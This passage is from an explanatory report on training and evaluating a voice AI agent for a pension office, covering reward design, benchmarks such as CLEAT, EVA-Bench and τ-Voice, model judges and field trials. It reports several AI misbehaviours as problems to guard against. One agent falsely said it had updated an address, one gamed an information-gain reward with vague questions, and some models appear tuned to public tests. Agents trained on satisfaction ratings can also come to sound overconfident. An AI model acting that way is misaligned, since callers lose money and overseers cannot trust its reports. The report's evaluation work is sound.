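The model also copies the clerks' bad habits. Staff on the US Social Security line often failed to check identity properly, and an agent trained on unfiltered recordings of their calls would learn to do the same. Good calls contain few examples of how to recover from mistakes an agent typically makes, such as mishearing a digit.

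In preference training, the model produces two versions of a reply, or of a whole call, from the same starting point, and a person or another model picks the better one. Training then makes the chosen version more likely relative to the other. This suits behaviour that is easier to recognise than to describe. For example, a clerk might prefer "I can't say yet when the missed payments will come" to "They should come soon" without being able to state a general rule.

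Researchers have recently applied this method to speech. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) built more than 150,000 pairs from spoken conversations and used an AI system to label them. The pairs covered both what the dialogue system said and when it spoke. *SDiaReward* (2026) used 11,000 pairs to train a model that scores spoken replies for content, coherence, naturalness and conversational style. An agent could score well on all four and still leave the widow with the wrong idea of where her money will go.

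A single preference between two replies also gives little information about the thousands of small choices that produce the sound of a voice. *WavAlign* (2026) therefore applies preferences only to the meaning of a reply and trains the sound separately.

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error:

1. A program plays a caller with a goal and some facts, such as a new account number.
2. The agent handles the same call several times, making different choices.
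3. Another program gives each attempt a score, called the reward.
4. Training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

An agent that learns by trial and error can discover approaches that no clerk demonstrated, but it needs a huge number of calls. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives this as the reason for simulating users, since a person would otherwise have to take part in every trial.

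### How CLEAT values a question

A question can reveal something about the user without helping the agent decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the customer prefers doesn't help, but asking when she has to arrive does. CLEAT is a form of reinforcement learning that measures this difference between questions.

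1. Training stops a simulated conversation at a point where the agent could ask something, and software lists up to six things to ask about.
2. The agent continues from there twice without a prescribed question, though it may still ask one of its own.
3. It continues three more times from the same point, starting with a question from the list. Two of these runs usually use a question that a small prediction model favours, and one uses a different question, in case the prediction is wrong.
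4. The simulated user has the same hidden goal in all five runs, so the scores are comparable.

The value of a question is then

average score after asking − average score without the prescribed question

If two runs without the question score 0 and 1, and two runs with it both score 1, the question is worth 0.5, the difference between the average scores. The prediction model learns to estimate this value, while the agent learns from the scores. Training repeats the comparison as the agent improves, because an agent that has learned to look something up no longer gains from asking about it. After training, the system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, the agent continues without asking.

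Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for up to 120 rounds with 16 stopping points each, or as many as 9,600 runs. They tested it on four sets of tasks divided into ten settings, and CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten. The table shows five of these settings.

| Task | Untrained model | Best other method | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
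| Judging whether a request needs a question | 65.7% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Airline customer service | 23.8% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Retail customer service | 20.9% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

CLEAT's lead on the customer-service tasks, which most resemble a pension call, is small enough that chance could explain much of it. Qwen3-14B, a larger model without this training, scored 35.7% on the retail tasks, so an office might gain as much from a better model as from the training.

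### Asking often and asking well

When a request lacked something important, the agent trained with CLEAT asked a question 86% of the time. Some other methods asked about as often but were much worse at judging whether a question was needed, because they also asked when nothing was missing. On another set of incomplete requests, however, CLEAT's agent obtained every missing detail in only 35% of tasks.

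Steering training towards the most informative questions sometimes lowered the success rate. On the airline tasks, agents trained this way succeeded 23.3% of the time, compared with 26.7% without steering and 35.0% when steered by CLEAT's own measure. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded for gaining information began to repeat vague questions. A vague question such as "Can you tell me more?" would be particularly unhelpful to a caller who doesn't know what the office needs.

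Bao and colleagues also tested having the agent ask more often. They removed about 40% of the sentences in simulated customers' replies, much as a bad phone line might. Telling the agent that replies could be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap, but barely changed its success. In a separate test, asking the customer to repeat once, when a needed detail seemed to be missing, recovered 41% of the loss, or 25% after the researchers excluded mislabelled cases. Asking after every gap recovered only 12%.

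### What a spoken version would need

CLEAT's simulated users exchange text with the agent, so the agent cannot mishear their answers. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a speech-to-speech model on the same tasks by text and by voice. The model got a name, number or similar value wrong in 2% of text runs and 32% of spoken ones.

They then trained the model on spoken calls with a simulated caller. At first nearly every attempt failed, so the model could learn little from comparing attempts. They fixed this by adding a small reward for each successful tool request. On a separate test with phone-quality sound, the training raised the success rate from 24% to 53%. The share of tasks in which the agent recovered after mishearing something rose from 42% to 62%. The share with wrong changes to records fell from 23% to 10%, which is still far too high for a pension office to use the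 agent without rules in code.

The agent also learned, without instruction, to ask callers to spell their names. This worked because the simulated caller could spell, but it would fail with the widow. An office that trains its own agent therefore needs simulated callers who can't spell, who pause between digits, and who sometimes say "yes" to a question they haven't understood.

Transcripts of real calls would make the simulated callers more realistic, but they don't show why someone said "yes". *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users on human conversations and adds people's own accounts of why they sent each message. A pension office could ask some callers, straight after a test call, what they thought they had agreed to.

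A spoken CLEAT would need several other changes:

- The list of questions should include checks on values the agent already has. A misheard account number isn't missing, so a search for missing facts would overlook it.
- Every run should start from the same recording, and the caller's answer should pass through speech recognition again, because the software may mishear that too.
- The score should include the caller's time and the risk that she hangs up. CLEAT treats a question as free unless the test sets a price.
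- The method should compare ways of asking, such as read-back, keypad input or a choice of two options. Following Peng and colleagues, it should also distinguish a noisy line from an unfamiliar word.

Simply training an agent on incomplete replies may not help it handle them. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, standard training with incomplete replies was no better for users who gave such replies than training with complete ones, beyond the variation between runs. Results improved when the agent noted what the task required and what was missing before each step, and training compared attempts that had reached the same situation. On booking tasks, these changes together raised a small model's success with incomplete replies from 72.0% to 76.8%.

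### Setting the reward

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for saving the correct account number and loses 0.1 points for asking the user to confirm it. The saved number is right 99% of the time if the agent doesn't ask and 99.8% of the time if it does. Whether the agent learns to ask depends on the penalty for saving a wrong number.

| Choice | Average reward if a wrong number costs 1 | Average reward if it costs 20 |
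|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 | 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 |
| Ask first | 0.998 − 0.002 − 0.1 = 0.896 | 0.998 − 0.04 − 0.1 = 0.858 |

With the small penalty, the agent learns to act without asking. Over 1,000 calls, it asks 1,000 fewer questions and sends eight more pensions to the wrong account. With the large penalty, it learns to ask. The switch comes at a penalty of 11.5, where the reward gained from the 0.8-point improvement in accuracy equals the reward lost by asking the question.

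This is the earlier rule for deciding when to ask, with points in place of minutes. In that example, a wrong number took up 600 minutes of the widow's time and a question took up half a minute, a ratio of 1,200 to 1. If the penalty for a question is 0.1 points, the penalty for a wrong number should be about 120 points.

The agent also needs a reward for abstaining. Suppose it loses 20 points for a wrong number and gains 0.5 for handing the call to a clerk. It should then hand over whenever its chance of being right after asking is below about 98.1%. If it gained 0.9 for a handover, it would do better to hand over even at 99.8%, and every caller would have to wait for a clerk.

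A well-chosen penalty can still fail because errors are rare. If the agent is right 99% of the time without asking and tries a call eight times, all eight attempts will be right 92% of the time (0.99^8), and in those cases asking appears to have no benefit. The office can train the agent on a much higher share of difficult numbers than callers give, but it must then test the agent on a normal mix to check that it doesn't ask too often.

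The score should also depend on how the agent reached the result. An agent that changes the right account without permission should fail, even if the final record is correct. Otherwise the office would repeat the mistake made in the shop experiment.

### Short calls and satisfied callers

Suppose a manager wants shorter calls and deducts 0.01 points per second. The full confirmation procedure takes about 80 seconds, so using it loses the agent 0.8 points. If a wrong change loses 20 points and a right one earns 1, the procedure is worthwhile only if it prevents an error in at least 3.8% of calls. An agent that makes errors less often than that will learn to skip every step it can.

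Code can stop the agent from skipping the key press, but the agent might still learn to say "Press 1 to get your pension" before the caller has understood the change. The office should have code play the description of the change from the saved draft, and exclude time spent on required checks from any measure of speed.

Satisfaction scores have a different problem because callers give them before they know whether the agent succeeded. In the utility-billing test by Meyer and colleagues, simulated callers often accepted a wrong result because they could hear the agent but couldn't see what it had done. If the agent tells the widow "Good news! Both missed payments will come next month," she will probably rate it higher than an agent that admits it can't find her life certificate. Training on those ratings would teach the agent to sound sure. It would be better to ask her after the payment date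 whether the money came, and to check her answer against the payment record.

### Feedback from people who cannot read

Written rating forms exclude people with low literacy, whose opinions matter most here. A facilitator can instead play a participant two recordings of the agent handling the same moment, each about ten seconds long, and ask which version of the agent they would rather deal with. Two is the right number of recordings for the same reason as in the phone singing contest.

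The facilitator should also ask, "What will happen to the money now?" because a participant may prefer the warmer recording and still misunderstand it. In that case, the office should train the agent on what she understood, and use her preference to choose between versions that people understand equally well.

Politeness can distort these answers badly. In the Bangalore experiment in *“Yours is better!”* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012), people tended to prefer whatever they thought the interviewer had made. The facilitator should therefore come from outside the office, present neither recording as their own, and let participants answer by pressing 1 or 2 out of sight. Some pairs should contain the same recording twice. If 70% of people choose the one they heard second, the order is influencing their answers. Other pairs should include an obvious mistake, such as the wrong pension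 amount, to show whether participants feel able to criticise.

The choice of facilitator also affects what people say. *Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities* (2021) warns that women in Uganda may be less willing to give opinions in front of men, and recommends interviewers who know the local dialect.

Community workers can help with the design, but they can't speak for every caller. In Maurya's Indian survey experiment, local health workers chose the voices, rather than the women who would hear them. The workers listened to five synthetic voices and picked the one that sounded closest to local speech and most suitable for sensitive questions. The project used a different voice in each of two states, and a much slower speed setting in one of them. *HiPLEX* (2026) similarly suggests that a system trained to match average human timing may not suit a particular listener.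 Some people like frequent sounds such as "hmm", while others find them intrusive.

The office should pay participants for their time and travel, in cash or by whatever method they already use. It should state the amount beforehand and pay it in full even if participants criticise the agent, skip questions or leave early. The facilitator should explain that neither the payment nor the answers will affect anyone's pension. These are proposals, and the office should ask local charities what amount would be fair.

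Facilitated sessions can't supply all the data for preference training. At 20 comparisons an hour, 11,000 comparisons would take 550 hours and 150,000 would take 7,500. It is more realistic to collect about 500 from callers, which takes 25 hours, and check how often an AI judge makes the same choices. If the judge often disagrees with the callers, the office shouldn't use it to label the rest.

Real calls offer another source of feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trains models on users' follow-up messages, which can reveal that an answer was wrong. This would work when the widow says, "No, the new bank." It would miss callers who thank the agent and hang up confused, so the office should also phone a random sample of callers who didn't correct the agent. Callers who let the office record a call for a clerk to check haven't agreed to its use in training, so the agent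 must ask for that separately and give the same service to people who refuse.

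## Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

An agent trained on simulated callers to confirm account numbers may still fail with real callers. The office should test it in stages, so that most failures happen before they can cause anyone to lose a pension.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | Whether the software understands people like the office's callers | How callers respond when the agent asks them something |
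| Simulated calls | How the agent handles thousands of calls, including fraud attempts | How real callers get confused, and how often |
| Supervised calls | Where real callers get lost, while a clerk listens and can step in | Rare errors, or how people behave when nobody is listening |
| Limited launch | Whether ordinary callers get the right payment | Very rare errors |
| Continuous monitoring | Rare errors, and changes in the agent or its callers | What happens to people who never get through |

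Recordings are a good way to test how an agent handles corrections such as "four, seven... no, wait". *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems on recordings of people who hesitated and corrected themselves. The best system passed 60% of the tasks, and self-corrections were among the most consistent causes of failure.

The office should keep its own test recordings private. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* found signs that some speech models may be tuned to public tests. Several models reproduced known mistakes in the reference transcripts and filled in words that the testers had removed from the audio.

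### Testing the whole call

An end-to-end benchmark tests everything from the caller's first words to the final state of the records. In *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) reviewed 91 evaluations and found that only 13 checked the records or a log of the actions taken. Of 21 benchmarks that measured task outcomes, five used real human speech. Their search wasn't exhaustive, but an office should still ask suppliers exactly what their scores measure. In one developer's report, for example, the system scored 82.5% for choosing the right tool but got both the tool and all the details right only 33.0% of the time.

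EVA-Bench, published in May 2026, has 213 scenarios in airline service, healthcare staff support and IT support. A call passes its accuracy test only if it meets three conditions:

- The final database exactly matches the correct one. A single wrong, missing or extra change fails the call.
- A language model judges that the agent was faithful to the policy, the records and what the caller said.
- An audio model listens to the agent and gives its speech at least 0.95 out of 1 for accuracy, with particular attention to names, codes and amounts.

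The third condition matters because the office may save the right account number while the agent reads out a wrong one. The table shows the three most accurate of the 12 systems that Bogavelli and colleagues tested.

| System | Right final database | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Met all three conditions | Would pass five times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 and Sonic 3 | 61% | 0.75 | 50% | 22% |
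| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash and Conversational v3 | 74% | 0.46 | 49% | 27% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 74% | 0.36 | 47% | 28% |

A buyer who looked only at the database would have ranked the first system lowest of the three. The differences in overall accuracy are too small to determine which system is best.

The last column gives the estimated chance that a system passes the same scenario on all five attempts. A system that passes a scenario four times in five has only a 33% chance (0.8^5) of passing five times in a row. A pension office will hear the same problem from thousands of people, so it needs an agent that is right nearly every time.

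*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks that agents can also do by text, which shows how much difficulty speech adds. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. Three voice systems completed 31–51% with clear American speech, and 26–38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. On the retail tasks, accents alone lowered xAI's score by 18 percentage points and Google's by one. The accented voices were synthetic, so results for real speakers may differ.

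Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls, in two sets, to see whether the agent or the simulated caller made the first serious mistake. The agent did in 79% of one set and 90% of the other. Identity checks were the main obstacle, because agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out. One agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having tried to change anything.

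Scores have risen quickly since then. *𝜏-voice*, by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best result rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. However, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the same Grok model 52.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 39.8%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Riley (2026) reported for SiliconANGLE that a newer model, Grok Voice 3.0, overtook OpenAI and Google in October on an index of speech-to-speech systems. An office can use these scores to choose which systems to try, but it has good reason to run its own tests, because two measurements of the same model differed by about 15 points.

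### Adding noise on purpose

A low score on noisy calls doesn't prove that noise caused the failures, because the agent might have failed in a quiet room too. TRACE, a procedure proposed by Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) in *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, separates the two by testing the same agent on two versions of one recording. For the widow's account number, it could work as follows:

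1. **Task:** Define the right result and the forbidden actions. The agent must send one request with the number ending 4179, and must not send anything before it has every digit.
2. **Recording:** Take a recording of a caller saying the number, and mark where each digit starts and ends.
3. **Acoustics:** Make a copy in which silence replaces the word "nine".
4. **Comparison:** Run the agent on both versions, with a fresh conversation and the same rules for the caller's replies.
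5. **Effects:** Compare how often the agent succeeds, takes a forbidden action or recovers the missing digit, and how many extra turns the caller needs.

An agent that guesses "nine" fails the test even though the guess is right, because it may guess wrong next time. It also fails if it sends a wrong number and then corrects it.

Ivry and colleagues illustrate the scoring with invented results for ten recordings. With the original recordings, nine calls succeed and one fails. When a word is missing, six succeed, so the missing word accounts for three of the four failures. Calls with forbidden actions rise from one to two, and the average number of extra turns from 0.1 to 0.8.

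TRACE has not yet been tested on real agents. In its example, the caller's later replies have no added noise. In a real call, a television like the one that ruined most calls in the utility-billing test would stay on, so the office should also run a version with noise throughout the call.

### Measuring safety in a call

A completed task isn't necessarily a safe one, since the agent may have changed the right record without asking. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, use several measures that suit a pension office:

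- **Irreversible action safety** is the share of risky, irreversible actions that the agent took only after the caller explicitly agreed.
- **Safety recall** is the share of necessary confirmations that the agent asked for.
- **Confirmation precision** is the share of the agent's confirmation questions that were necessary.
- **Recovery turns** are the average number of turns it takes to recover from an error.

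The table applies them to four invented calls. It also includes two outcomes that EVA-Bench and τ-Voice can't measure, because their callers are programs and no payment follows the call.

| | Widow changes her bank | Man in hospital redirects one payment | Woman asks for opening hours | Man stops a supplement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary confirmations | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Necessary ones the agent asked for | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
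| Unnecessary ones it asked for | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Risky actions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Risky actions after a clear "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Turns to recover from an error | 2 | Never recovered | – | 4 | 6 |
| Caller can say what was done | Yes | No | – | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Right benefit arrives later | Yes | No | – | Yes | 2 of 3 |

Irreversible action safety is 2 out of 3 (67%), and safety recall is 4 out of 5 (80%). Four of the agent's seven confirmation questions were necessary, so confirmation precision is 57%. The agent took an average of three turns to recover from each of the two errors it fixed.

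The office shouldn't combine confirmation precision, safety recall and recovery turns into one score, because low safety recall can cause callers to lose a pension, which is more serious than the time wasted by low confirmation precision. It should also report the share of errors recovered alongside the average number of turns taken to recover. Otherwise, an agent could lower its average by abandoning errors that take many turns to fix.

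All four measures can have perfect scores even when the caller has not benefited. The system may record a neighbour's "yes" as the caller's explicit agreement, or a clerk may later reject the request without telling anyone. Someone outside the office can check whether callers know what was done by asking a random sample of them, "What will happen to your money now?" and comparing their answers with the records. To find out whether the caller was paid, the office should check the payment records after the next payment date and ask the caller whether the money came.

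### Can a model judge the calls?

Reviewers in the study by Singh and colleagues took 24 to 36 minutes per call, so one person would need about 150 hours to review 300 calls. Using a language model as the reviewer could save much of that time. The researchers compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 voice-agent conversations about retail orders and telecom problems. The table shows the average scores for telecoms, where the human and model scores differed most.

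| Measure | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Irreversible action safety | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Safety recall | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Goal achieved after misheard speech | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Recovery turns | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

People and models roughly agreed on turn efficiency, which is the smallest number of turns a task needs divided by the number the agent took. On irreversible action safety, which the study defines as the share of risky actions that followed a clear "yes", the human scores were four to six times as high as the models' scores. People counted almost every risky action as confirmed, while the models counted only one in five.

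Singh and colleagues say the human reviewers were stricter about safety than the models, which is the opposite of what their definition implies. In one set of telecom calls, one reviewer's average for safety recall was above 100%, which is impossible for a share. The people and the models may not have been measuring the same thing. The researchers suggest that the models were inconsistent when the agent rightly passed a risky request to a human, sometimes giving the agent credit and sometimes marking it down for not finishing the job. In retail, the safety scores differed by less than a factor of two.

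The models scored recovery from misheard speech far too highly. An office that relied on their scores would think its telecom agent reached the caller's goal five or six times as often as people judged. People also found recovery hard to score. In one set of telecom calls, the three reviewers' averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 recovery turns. The office should agree on written examples of what counts as a recovery before scoring starts.

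Some AI judges assess the recording itself. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* points out that a transcript can look complete even when it omits or changes what someone said. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, July 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three people on 209 recordings. The model and the people each scored eight qualities, such as clarity and pronunciation, from 1 to 5.

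On six of the eight qualities, the model came within a point of the human average for 60–92% of recordings. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because people gave most recordings high marks. After correction for chance, the three human raters barely agreed with one another. The model's clarity scores didn't drop for any of eight clips with badly distorted sound, while the raters' dropped for all eight. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated clarity 1.5 points lower than people did on average, so an office can't assume that a model used as a judge stays accurate after an upgrade.

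The scoring guide is also a problem for a pension office. An agent that mispronounces one digit can still get 3 out of 5 for pronunciation, which is defined as "acceptable" in the guide. But if a widow hears one wrong digit in her account number, she can't use the number.

In an audit, code should check whatever the records can settle, such as whether the system logged the caller's agreement before making a change. A model can measure call length, count repeated questions and suggest which calls to review. Two people should listen to the recordings, score safety and recovery from errors independently, and then compare their scores. They need to hear a random sample as well as the calls the model flags, or they won't find the problems the model misses.

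The office can test the judge on a mix of 50 calls with known errors and 50 good ones. It should repeat this test whenever the model or its instructions change.

### Do simulated callers resemble real ones?

EVA-Bench gives each simulated caller a goal and a decision tree that removes any doubt about what the caller wants. Seven reviewers checked 50 of its airline calls and found them all realistic. But they judged whether a real customer might plausibly say these things, and a pensioner who can't read may say something quite different. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their own simulated callers are more patient than real ones and have perfect memories. They also told the agents to have callers spell names letter by letter, which people who can't read may not be able to do.

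The better caller described below draws on the behaviour of real callers in the earlier field studies.

| Usual simulated caller | Better simulated caller |
|---|---|
| Knows exactly what it wants | Knows only that the money has stopped |
| Spells whenever the agent asks | Can't spell, and may go silent |
| Receives the agent's words as text | Hears them over a phone line and may mishear |
| Remembers every condition | Forgets the first by the time it hears the third |
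| Says "yes" only when it agrees | Sometimes says "yes" to be polite |
| Is alone in a quiet room | Has a helper or a television nearby |
| Stays until the end | Hangs up when its credit or patience runs out |

The program should also keep a list of what the caller believes. If the caller ends the call believing that the two missed payments will arrive tomorrow, when they won't, the agent has failed even if the database is correct.

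Automatic quality checks can remove realistic confusion from tests with simulated callers. EVA-Bench discards and reruns conversations in which the simulated caller strays from its goal, and about 12% of trials in four systems needed rerunning because of simulator errors. This is sensible when the goal is clear. But a real caller might confuse two letters from the office, so the office should include that confusion in the simulated caller's instructions to keep the check from rejecting it.

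The office can then compare the simulator with supervised calls that it didn't use to build the simulator. It should measure how often callers pause within a number, go silent, say "yes" to a question that isn't yes-or-no, or hang up. If real callers give such a "yes" in 20% of calls and simulated callers in 5%, the simulator needs adjusting. The office should make the comparison separately for each dialect.

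It is more important that the simulator ranks the agents correctly than that its failure rates are accurate. Suppose 30% of real callers fail with the old version and 20% with the new one. If the simulator gives 12% and 8%, its failure rates are much too low, but it still ranks the new version as better. If it ranks the old version as better, the office shouldn't use it to choose between them.

### How many calls are enough

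Suppose the agent handles 300 supervised calls without a wrong action. By the same rule as for the clerks' checks, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would complete 300 calls without an error about 5% of the time (0.99^300). At that rate, the next 50,000 calls would lead to about 500 wrong actions. If each one misdirected a single monthly pension payment of 3,000 rupees, the total could reach 1.5 million rupees before anyone noticed.

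| Calls without a wrong action | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong actions possible in 50,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

If 30 of the 300 calls came from Bhojpuri speakers, the upper limit on the error rate for that group is about 10%. If they also made 10% of the 50,000 calls, the agent could make nearly 500 errors on those 5,000 calls. The test can therefore show no errors overall even if the agent serves one group very poorly.

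The number of calls can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If only one caller in five asks for a change, 300 calls contain 60 chances to make a wrong change. Even if the agent makes none, the upper confidence limit on its error rate is 5% of changes. 30,000 simulated calls without an error show only that the agent rarely fails with the simulator.

### A field trial

Several of the deployed services described earlier publish usage figures but don't compare their callers with people who didn't use the service. A pension office can make this comparison during its limited launch by randomly sending half of the callers who agree to take part to the agent and the other half to a human operator. Anyone who calls again should stay in the same group. The operators should keep their usual queue, because without the agent, callers may have to wait an hour for an operator.

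Callers must still be able to leave the agent and ask for a person. The office should count callers who do so, and those who hang up, in the group it first assigned them to. Otherwise the agent would look better whenever confused callers gave up on it.

The main result should be the share of callers who receive the right benefit by a fixed date. The office should also report how many wrong actions were taken, how many callers can say what was done, and how long each caller spent, including waiting and repeat calls. It should publish these results by language or dialect, sex, age, and whether the caller had a helper. To learn about literacy without embarrassing callers, an interviewer can ask, "When a letter comes from us, do you read it yourself or does someone read it to you?"

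Suppose operators get the right benefit to 90% of callers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85% with the agent, the trial needs about 700 callers using the agent and 700 using operators. It would need the same numbers from each group the office wants to check as reliably, so the office may have to recruit extra Bhojpuri speakers.

Detecting rare wrong actions takes far more calls. To tell a 1% error rate from a 0.5% rate, the trial would need about 4,700 callers in each group. Clerks should therefore approve every change during the trial, so that the office can count the agent's errors before they harm anyone.

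The office should write its stopping rules before the first call:

| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| A change goes through without recorded agreement | Stops all changes by the agent, because the code has failed |
| A payment goes to the wrong person after an agent error | Stops that type of change until it finds the cause, and replaces the money |
| Six or more of the first 100 account numbers in any group are wrong | Sends that group's changes to operators |
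| Callers wait beyond the promised date for a clerk's approval | Takes no new agent requests until it clears the backlog |

The third rule allows for chance errors. An agent that gets 2% of numbers wrong has less than a 2% chance of making six or more errors in 100. An agent that gets 10% wrong will trigger the rule about 94% of the time. Checking many groups will produce some false alarms, but these only send a few callers to an operator unnecessarily.

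Someone who isn't responsible for the launch should have the power to stop it. Good initial results aren't a reason to end the trial early, because errors may not appear until the first payment date.

### Monitoring after launch

After the trial, the office can raise the number of calls gradually, with a daily limit on changes so that a new fault can't affect thousands of people overnight. Every month it should review a random sample of calls from each group. OpenAI's *voice agent evaluation* recommends tracing a request from what the user meant, through the actions the system took, to what it finally told the user. A pension office should also check the resulting payment.

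The agent may change even when the office does nothing, because a supplier can update the speech recognition or the language model. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates. Before accepting one, the office should rerun its private recordings, its simulated calls and every past failure it can reproduce. It should also run a small set of these tests every night, in case the supplier changes something without notice.

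Results from before an update are also weaker evidence about the current agent. An office that reviews 25 calls a month will have 300 after a year, but if the supplier replaced the model in month nine, only the last 75 or so test the current agent. Even if none of those calls contains an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4%. The office should therefore review more calls after each update, and go back to having clerks approve every change until it has reviewed enough of them.

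The mix of callers also changes after launch. When a bank closes its village branches, for example, many people will ring at once about new accounts, and they may have less experience with phone services than earlier callers. The office should watch for sudden changes in hang-ups, repeat calls and requests to speak to a person, and listen to calls from the affected area.

Some people will be missing from all of this data because their calls never connect or they stopped trying. Once a year, the office can visit a random sample of pensioners whose payments have stopped, including those who never called. A visit might reveal that a widow rang twice, hung up both times and still has no pension, even though the call log would show only two short calls.
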